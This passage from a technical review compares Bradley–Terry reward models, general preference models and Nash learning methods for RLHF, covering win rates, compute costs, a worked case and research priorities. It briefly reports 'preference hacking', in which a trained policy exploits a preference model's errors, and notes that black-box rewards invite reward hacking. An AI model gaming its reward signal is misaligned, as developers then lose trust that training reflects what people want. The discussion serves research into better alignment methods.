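A BT reward model could also supply the payoff, as sigmoid(r(y) − r(y′)). The game would then have no cycles, and without a KL penalty its solution would be the highest-scoring response. To make use of non-transitive preferences, the developer needs a model that can represent them, such as a pair-input model or GPM.

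The guarantee therefore holds for the learned preferences, not for people's actual ones. Munos and colleagues found an example of this difference when they trained a policy only to beat the initial policy. The trained policy beat the initial one 94% of the time but lost to an ordinary RLHF policy 85% of the time. They suspect "preference hacking", in which the policy exploits errors that the preference model makes when comparing it with that one opponent.

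### Algorithms for finding the equilibrium

The simplest method is self-play, in which a policy trains to beat its own current responses. If preferences form a cycle, self-play can cycle through policies without converging. Averaging all the past policies fixes this in theory, but storing many copies of a large language model is impractical, so researchers have looked for methods whose final policy is close to the equilibrium.

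Munos and colleagues propose Nash-MD, which trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the reference policy. The blend is the product of the two policies' probabilities, each raised to a power, rescaled to sum to one. After T exact updates, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). At β = 0.008 and T = 10,000 this bound is 12.5, which is too loose to be very informative about a real run. The practical version also takes only one gradient step per update, so its updates are not exact.

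In *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025) damp the circling by making each update in two stages. The algorithm takes a trial step and estimates win rates against the resulting policy. It then returns to the starting point and uses those win rates for the real step.

*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) introduces Nash Prox, which adds a second KL penalty to hold the policy near a slowly updated copy of itself. The original penalty still holds the policy near the reference policy.

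Such methods may also need to explore. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies exploration as a key obstacle for online Nash learning, adds an adversarial policy to address it, and reports gains over RLHF and Nash baselines with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

### How well the trained policies do

The table shows the main policy-level results. Each win rate is for the first policy named, and AI models made all the judgments.

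| Study | Comparison | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | Nash-MD against RLHF with a BT reward | 59.8 |
| Munos and colleagues | Self-play against RLHF with a BT reward | 48.9 |
| Zhou and colleagues | EGPO against the reference policy | 77.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Nash-MD against the reference policy | 72.9 |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | Nash Prox against online DPO | 53.4 |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | Nash Prox against online IPO | 56.3 |
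| Tiapkin and colleagues | Online DPO against online IPO | 52.8 |

For text summarization, Munos and colleagues trained a pair-input preference model and a BT reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 comparisons. Accuracy peaked at about 78% for the preference model and about 76% for the reward model. They then trained smaller policies for 10,000 steps, and PaLM 2 Large judged 2,000 pairs of summaries for each comparison between policies.

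Nash-MD's 59.8% win rate against RLHF is the best of several settings of its mixing weight, which controls how much the opponent resembles the reference policy. At weights of 0.125, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.5, the win rates were 59.8%, 51.9%, 56.1% and 50.1%. Sampling error is at most about 2.3 points, so the jumps between neighbouring settings suggest that training runs vary a lot. Munos and colleagues say the comparison doesn't show which approach is better, because the reward and preference models differ in quality.

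The KL penalties also differed. Suppose people prefer one of two responses 55% of the time. At the RLHF run's β of 0.05, the best policy multiplies that response's relative probability by about 55. At the Nash runs' β of 0.008, the factor is about 518. The runs may not have reached these optima, but the Nash optimum was a more strongly optimized policy on this kind of pair.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to act as the true preference function. The same model supplied the training signal and judged the results, so EGPO's lead shows that it optimized that model well. They didn't include a BT baseline.

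They also claim to have found non-transitive preferences among the trained policies. A policy trained with the MPO method beat a Nash-MD policy 53.6% of the time, but it beat the reference policy 71.9% of the time, compared with 72.8% for Nash-MD. This violates strong stochastic transitivity by about one point, but it isn't a cycle, since MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference. Win rates between policies can violate strong stochastic transitivity even if BT holds for every pair of responses.

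### Does non-transitivity explain the gains?

Nash methods usually train on fresh responses from the current policy, which could improve a policy even if BT were exactly right. An experiment that isolates the effect of non-transitivity would train two policies with the same algorithm and fresh sampling, and change only the preference model from BT to a general one.

None of the Nash learning studies in the table does this. In the experiment by Munos and colleagues, the RLHF policy also trained on its own fresh responses, so freshness doesn't explain the 59.8%. But self-play with the general preference model only tied with RLHF. The gain appeared when Munos and colleagues changed the opponent, which suggests the training method mattered more than the preference model.

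The experiment by Tiapkin and colleagues comes closer. They trained Gemma-3-4B with online DPO, online IPO and Nash Prox, using fresh responses and the same 2-billion-parameter judge for each, and had Gemma-3-27B compare the results. Online DPO, which relies on BT, beat online IPO, a form of self-play that doesn't. Nash Prox, which is essentially online IPO with the extra penalty, beat both, so its lead seems to come from greater stability.

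Online DPO diverged in a synthetic game that Tiapkin and colleagues built so that BT couldn't fit it. This confirms the theory but doesn't show how often a real judge produces such preferences.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, show that a method derived from the Nash game can depend little on non-transitivity. They re-implemented the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO). In each round, the current policy writes several responses to each prompt, GPT-4o rates them along with its own response, and pairs with a large enough rating gap become training data for a DPO update. After three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%.

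GPT-4o's ratings put the responses to each prompt in a single order, so the pairs can't form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues describe the method as an iterative, on-policy form of DPO with the same objective. Removing GPT-4o's responses from the candidates, or no longer reusing pairs from earlier rounds, lowered the final win rate by 6 to 10 points. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusions about online DPO and SPPO, since their runs of both ended below the starting model. GPT-4o was both teacher and judge, which could inflate the gain, because judges tend to favour models trained on their own outputs.

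Nash methods may also have an advantage on these tests that is unrelated to cycles. Suppose BT is exactly right, and policy X's responses score 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, while policy Y's always score 0.5. X has the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5, but Y wins 56% of comparisons. Whenever a test counts wins, a method that trains for wins will look better than one that trains for average reward.

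The cleanest comparison is the earlier one by Zhang and colleagues, in which only the preference model changed and GPM didn't clearly produce better policies. SPPO can also do well without a general preference model. In those runs, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% with an 8B BT reward model. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) reports 38.8% from the same starting model, though the two set-ups differ.

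### What it costs to score eight responses

To score K responses to a prompt, BT and GPM need K passes, while a pair-input model needs K(K − 1)/2, or twice that to average over both orders. The table gives the pass and token counts for K = 8, assuming a 500-token prompt and 500-token responses.

| Method | Passes | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| BT, GPM or distributional reward | 8 | 8,000 |
| Three separate group models | 24 | 24,000 |
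| Pair-input, one order | 28 | 42,000 |
| Pair-input, both orders | 56 | 84,000 |
| Knockout tournament, three repeats | 21 | 31,500 |

Over 10,000 prompts and three epochs, BT needs 240,000 passes and a pair-input model needs 840,000 or 1.68 million. An AI judge that writes out its reasoning needs even more compute because it generates text for every comparison.

Tournaments reduce the number of comparisons. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have an AI judge compare responses in knockout rounds, repeat the tournament several times, and use the total number of wins as the reward. With eight responses compared in pairs, one tournament takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons, so three tournaments take 21, compared with 28 for comparing all pairs.

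Using fewer comparisons didn't consistently improve quality. After one epoch, the 21-comparison tournament scored 52.3 on a benchmark of long research reports, compared with 46.3 for all pairs and 42.8 for the best method that scored each response separately. After two epochs, it fell to 47.8, while all pairs reached 50.6 and a method that scored each response separately reached 50.7. Other tournament settings scored up to 55.1, but scores didn't rise steadily with more repeats.

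*Reasoning Arena* (2026) cuts the number of comparisons to about K by choosing opponents while responses are still arriving. Raw win rates would then depend on which opponents each response faced, so the method fits a BT model to the verdicts and uses its scores as rewards. A pipeline can therefore use pairwise judging and still be subject to BT's restriction.

Nash learning doesn't need to compare every pair of responses, because it can compare each response with one sampled opponent. The extra compute goes to generation. Nash-MD samples opponents from the blended policy, which requires running two language models for every token. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of their language-model experiments because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours with the available implementations.

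### A decision procedure

The checks below are ordered from least to most work. The early steps help whether or not BT is misspecified, and they change the data that a later test of BT would use.

1. Find out what the accuracy figure measures. Collect two labels per pair on a sample that includes contested prompts, and compare the model's accuracy with the ceiling that annotator agreement implies.
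2. Ask people to compare checkpoints from different stages of training. If an earlier checkpoint wins, stop there or raise the KL penalty.
3. Retrain the reward model on every label instead of the majority label. If annotators favour long or assertive answers for no good reason, change how they label.
4. Ask some annotators about the same contested pairs twice. If people are consistent but disagree with each other, give the reward model the user's group where the product has that information, and try distributional rewards where it doesn't. If people contradict themselves, collect more labels and allow ties.
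5. Train BT and GPM several times each with equal tuning, and compare them on pairs where annotators agree. If GPM wins by more than the variation between runs, train a policy with each and compare them at similar KL divergence and answer length.
6. Consider a pair-input model or Nash learning only if the GPM policy wins that comparison, or if people's choices depend on details that a model can see only when it reads both responses.

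### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. A team has a BT reward model that scores 91% on held-out comparisons. Annotators split on 30% of the prompts, and the policy's answers get longer with every round of training. The team has three labels for each of its 60,000 training pairs and trains on the majority label.

The 91% can't describe individual choices on all prompts. To reach it, annotators would have to favour the same response 70% of the time on the contested 30% of prompts, even if they were unanimous on the rest. The team finds that its test set excludes pairs on which annotators split. It collects two new labels on each of 1,000 pairs, 300 of them contested.

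| | Annotators agree | Ceiling | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontested (70%) | 90% | 90–94.7% | 88% |
| Contested (30%) | 52% | 52–60% | 55% |
| All pairs | 78.6% | 78.6–84.3% | 78.1% |

A better model that still pools everyone could gain between 0.5 and 6.2 points.

Next, the team looks at answer length. It compares three checkpoints with the starting policy, using an AI judge.

| Checkpoint | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
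|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | 60% | 58% |
| 2 | 420 | 66% | 61% |
| 3 | 560 | 70% | 55% |

*RainbowPO* (2024) explains that AlpacaEval computes the length-controlled rate by fitting a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length, then setting that difference to zero. Here the raw rate keeps rising while the length-controlled rate falls after checkpoint 2. Because controlling for length could also penalize useful detail, the team asks people to compare checkpoints 2 and 3 on 500 prompts. They prefer checkpoint 2 on 280, which is 2.7 standard errors above an even split, so the team returns to it. Switching to GPM would have been a poor first response, since GPM's answers were longer than BT's in every comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

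The team then retrains the reward model on all 180,000 labels, which requires no new annotation. Its average confidence on contested pairs falls from 78% to 62%. With β = 0.5, a pair at the old average would multiply the probability of the favoured response relative to the other by 12.6, compared with 2.7 for a pair at the new average.

To find out why people disagree, the team asks annotators to judge 200 of the contested pairs again two weeks later. Annotators contradict themselves on 20% of these pairs, while two different people disagree on 48%, so most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between annotators. The team had recorded annotators' occupations, and most of the split is between software developers, who want short answers, and students, who want each step explained.

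The product stores account type, so the team adds it to the BT model's input. Accuracy rises from 55% to 68% on contested pairs, above the 60% limit for any model that pools the two groups, and from 78.1% to 82.0% overall. Scoring eight responses still takes eight passes through the model.

Finally, the team trains BT and GPM four times each and tests them on 8,000 pairs from the original, filtered test set. GPM averages 91.3% accuracy and BT 91.0%. The standard deviation between runs is half a point, and the models disagree about which response is better on 10% of pairs, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.5 points. GPM may therefore offer no gain, and a gain of more than about 1.3 points is unlikely, so the team keeps BT. If GPM had led by two points, the team would have had reason to train a second policy, at a similar distance from the starting model, and ask people to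 compare the two.

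## Where research effort should go

A developer can use the steps above to decide whether to replace the Bradley–Terry model (BT) in one pipeline. Whether researchers should work on replacing it also depends on how much training still uses BT rewards, because a better preference model can improve only the part of training that learns from preferences.

### How much of post-training uses BT rewards

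No laboratory seems to publish how much of its post-training (everything after pretraining) relies on each kind of reward, but general descriptions suggest that BT is still standard. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert claims that almost everyone who trains on preferences reduces them to a chosen and a rejected response for the BT loss. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes scalar (single-score) reward models as the basis of most reinforcement learning pipelines for general-purpose models. Neither gives a count, and the second comes from researchers proposing an alternative.

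Labs' own accounts are more mixed. For tasks with checkable answers, such as maths and code, developers use rules or test cases and need no preference model. They handle other tasks in different ways. Alibaba's Qwen3 used three kinds of reward, according to BestHub's *How Qwen3 Achieves Multi-Stage Pretraining, Long-Context, and Thought-Controlled RL*, a secondary summary. Rules checked instructions and formats, a language model scored outputs against reference answers, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored outputs without reference answers. The last sounds like a BT reward model, although there are other ways to train a reward model on preferences.

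For tasks without checkable answers, the Kimi team at Moonshot AI has its K2 model judge its own responses against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek stopped using conventional scalar reward models for hard-to-verify tasks. The language model now evaluates outputs itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to write and judge at the same time. DeepSeek claims that this works better and needs only a small set of human annotations.

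Most of this evidence comes from Chinese developers that publish their methods, and even they leave gaps. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* scores Alibaba 0 for disclosing how it acquires training data. System cards from closed labs mostly report safety and capability tests, not how the developer built its rewards. Lambert notes that outsiders can't check whether a commercial model reflects the instructions its annotators received.

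### Dropping BT without dropping the single score

Like the regression and classifier rewards described earlier, some newer judges drop the BT loss but keep a single score per response. In *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) train an image generator with judges that reason step by step and score each image separately.

Rubric judges often learn from the same human comparisons as BT models. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) alternates between training a judge and training a model that writes rubrics. The judge scores each response separately, so, like a BT model, it can't fit cyclic preferences. It gets a reward when its scores put two responses in the order that people chose. The rubric writer gets a reward when its rubric helps the judge do this, with a penalty for long or repetitive rubrics.

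*MatrixReward* (2026) points out that rubrics don't by themselves put scores on a common scale across prompts or judges, so the choice between scoring and comparing responses still matters. *Open Rubric System* uses comparison, with a judge that evaluates each pair in both orders. It records a preference only if the two verdicts match and otherwise labels the responses "Same". This removes the order effect but discards information. The judges Jha tested reversed 24% to 45% of their verdicts when the order changed, so this method would turn that many of their comparisons into ties.

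The share of training that uses BT rewards therefore understates how much training assumes a single score. It may also understate how much users would notice an improvement. Suppose preference rewards guide 20% of training, and a better preference model raises the win rate by five points on the kinds of request they cover. The overall gain is one point if those kinds make up 20% of users' requests, and three points if they make up 60%. Creative writing, tone and advice on contested moral questions have no verifier, so the reward has to come from some kind of judgment.

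### Changing the structure of the reward first

Zhang and colleagues, who developed GPM, and Umer and colleagues, who built GPRL on it, would first change the form of the reward. Umer and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning does poorly on open-ended tasks because of the reward's form rather than its strength.

Several BT scores might work as well as GPM. Umer and colleagues respond that earlier methods with several scalar rewards require the developer to choose in advance which qualities to reward, and give no signal during training when the policy exploits one of them. Not having to choose the qualities is an advantage of GPM, but a developer could also monitor several BT scores during training.

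GPRL's largest gains by category are also on tasks where developers could often use a verifier. It scored 1.00 points higher than the best iterative baseline on MT-Bench coding, and 2.84 points higher than the BT run on WildBench's maths and data tasks. MT-Bench has only 80 prompts in total, so the coding result is noisy. Umer and colleagues say that GPRL's gains on maths and coding aren't a substitute for training with verifiers. The case for GPM would be stronger if the gains were largest on tasks without a verifier.

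### Improving the data first

The case for working on data first rests mostly on results from earlier sections, such as the eight-point spread between training datasets. Lambert also calls collecting and processing preference data the most opaque part of post-training. He describes a typical contract, worth about $500,000, in which the developer throws away much of the first batches while settling the instructions. If developers waste this much, better collection should help a lot even without changing the model.

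However, more labels only help if they measure the right thing, and Lambert doubts that they always do. Preferences drift during and after labelling, and they depend on how the interface frames the question. Paid annotators may want different things from users, and it isn't clear whether they follow their instructions or their own values. If so, collecting more labels in the same way would give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. This is a good objection to buying more data, but it doesn't count against research on how to collect it.

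### Deciding how to combine preferences first

Other researchers would start with whose preferences count and how to combine them. In a 2024 position paper led by Vincent Conitzer, Lambert and his co-authors argue that social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, should guide these choices. The earlier example supports their concern, because the pooled model served a minority badly with almost no loss of average accuracy.

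Social choice theory also contains a famous obstacle, Arrow's impossibility theorem. With three or more options, no rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

- if everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B
- the group's ranking of A against B depends only on how individuals rank A against B
- no single person's ranking always decides the result

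BT violates the second condition. In the earlier example with a Condorcet winner, its ranking of A and B depended on how often C appeared. Majority votes on each pair meet all three conditions but can form a cycle, so they don't always produce a ranking. A general preference model trained on pooled labels reproduces those cycles. Adding up people's scores avoids the theorem by using the strength of preferences as well as their order, but the developer then has to decide how to compare one person's scores with another's.

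The theorem therefore means that a developer has to choose which condition to give up. It doesn't favor any particular model, and research on preference models can't settle the choice. A more practical objection is that nobody knows how much of the disagreement in typical RLHF data is lasting. If most of it is noise, new rules for combining preferences would help little.

### Moving away from preference scores

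A fourth view, reflected in DeepSeek's and Moonshot's use of rubric judges, is that developers should stop training reward models that output opaque scores. *CDRRM* (2026) argues that BT training produces a black-box reward function that is prone to reward hacking, and proposes judging pairs of responses by explicit criteria instead.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) warns that fixed rubrics can be incomplete or go out of date as the policy changes. Fixed reward models have the same problem. The paper's method compares responses during training and extracts new criteria from their differences. This gained up to 8 percentage points over training only on human-written rubrics, so even a rubric-based pipeline benefited from pairwise comparisons.

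The most serious objection is that an AI judge can reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared judges' written critiques with human critiques of the same responses. Among correct verdicts, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's had a flawed critique, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of a 7-billion-parameter judge's. In maths problems, by contrast, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

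A verdict has only two possible values, so a random guess is right half the time. A judge that reasons soundly on 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest is right on 80% of them, and a quarter of its correct verdicts are guesses. Training it only on whether the verdict was right rewards those guesses too.

These percentages may be too high. Wang and colleagues counted a critique as sound if its main points matched the human's, but a judge can have good reasons that the human didn't mention. They checked their matching method on only 49 examples, where its best version was about 94% accurate. The judges are also from 2025, and newer ones may reason better. Still, rewarding judges for matching human critiques made them more accurate than rewarding only their verdicts, so replacing scores with judges may require more detailed human feedback.

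Rubrics also don't settle disagreements between annotators. If half want caution and half want a direct answer, someone still has to decide how much weight each criterion gets.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The main dispute about preference models is whether GPRL's gains come from representing cycles or from keeping several scores separate. No published experiment seems to distinguish these explanations, but an experiment with a modified GPM could.

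As shown earlier, a GPM block whose second number is always 1 reduces to a difference between two BT scores. Fixing the second number in all three blocks therefore gives three scores per response and

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid( [r₁(A) + r₂(A) + r₃(A)] − [r₁(B) + r₂(B) + r₃(B)] )

This is a BT model whose score is the total. It is GPM with cycles switched off, and researchers can train both versions on the same overall preferences. (GPM's rescaling of vectors to length one would have to go in the scalar version, and a cap on each score could replace it.)

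They would then train policies with three rewards:

1. the BT total, r₁ + r₂ + r₃
2. the same three scores, each normalized within the group of responses and then added
3. GPM's three block scores, normalized and added in the same way

The first two share a reward model, so any difference between them comes from the separate normalization. A difference between the last two should come mainly from cycles. The labels determine only the total of the three scalar scores, so training could produce three copies of the same score. A penalty on correlation between the scores would prevent this, and GPM's blocks should get the same penalty. GPRL's drift controller should be off in every run.

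Rewards should be compared at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. Checkpoints at three KL levels, each four times the previous one, would cover a useful range. If the middle level is at the peak of the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, the curve predicts 85% of the peak gain at the lower level and 61% at the higher one. Three runs per reward, with three checkpoints each, would take nine training runs in total.

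People would compare the first reward's policy with the second's, and the second's with the third's, at each KL level. They would do this separately for prompts on which earlier annotators agreed and prompts on which they disagreed. Detecting a 55% win rate takes about 785 judgments, so the 12 comparisons need about 9,400. At an assumed $10 per judgment, that would cost $94,000, less than a fifth of the contract in Lambert's example. If random variation in training typically shifts a policy's win rate by two points, the smallest difference that three runs can reliably detect rises from five points to about seven.

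| Result | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| All three policies tie at every KL level | Neither cycles nor separate scores matter much, so work on data and generalization |
| Separate scores beat the total, and GPM adds nothing | Normalization explains GPRL's gain, and developers can keep BT |
| GPM beats separate scores on agreed prompts, by more at higher KL | Cycles matter under optimization, and BT is a bottleneck |
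| GPM beats separate scores only on contested prompts | Pooling probably causes the cycles, so test a BT model that knows the user's group first |
| The BT total wins | The extra structure adds noise, and GPRL's lead came from its controller or its AI judge |

A tie would rule out only gains larger than the experiment can detect. Researchers should also have an AI judge rate the same pairs. If its ratings gave the same ordering as people's on contested prompts, later experiments could use the AI judge instead of human raters and cost much less.

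### Which measurements to make first

Not every measurement needs new policies. The table lists the main options, starting with the cheapest.

| Measurement | New human judgments | New training | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT against GPM on MultiPref's individual labels, by agreement band | None | Several reward models | Whether GPM deserves further tests |
| The same annotators judging contested pairs twice | About 700 | None | Whether to pool annotators or model groups |
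| 100 groups of three responses, with 30 votes on each pair | 9,000 | None | Whether people's preferences depart from BT by much |
| The three-reward policy experiment | About 9,400 | Reward models and nine policy runs | Whether to replace BT, split its score or leave it alone |

Existing datasets with repeated labels are the best place to start, since using them requires only compute. If GPM doesn't predict people's choices better than Bradley–Terry even where annotators agree, the argument for it depends entirely on what happens under strong optimization. The second measurement requires few resources and would help researchers decide whether pluralism or annotation quality deserves more attention.

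The third would give the first direct estimate of how far typical human preferences between chatbot responses depart from BT. With 30 votes per pair, a single group of three responses is too noisy to judge, but pooling 100 groups could detect a typical departure of about seven percentage points. The result would be less useful for choosing a training method, because even a large departure might not harm the policy, and a small average departure could hide rare errors that optimization magnifies. If money is short, the policy experiment should come first.

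Another leaderboard comparison of reward models would take little effort but change little. Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since developers care about the trained policy and, ultimately, what people want from it. *From Approximation to Emergence* also warns against treating a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of value.

Labs could also help without collecting new data by publishing what share of their training prompts uses each kind of reward and how many of those rewards start from human comparisons. If BT-style scores are used for only a few percent of prompts, even a clear improvement from GPM would matter mainly for the open-ended requests those prompts represent.
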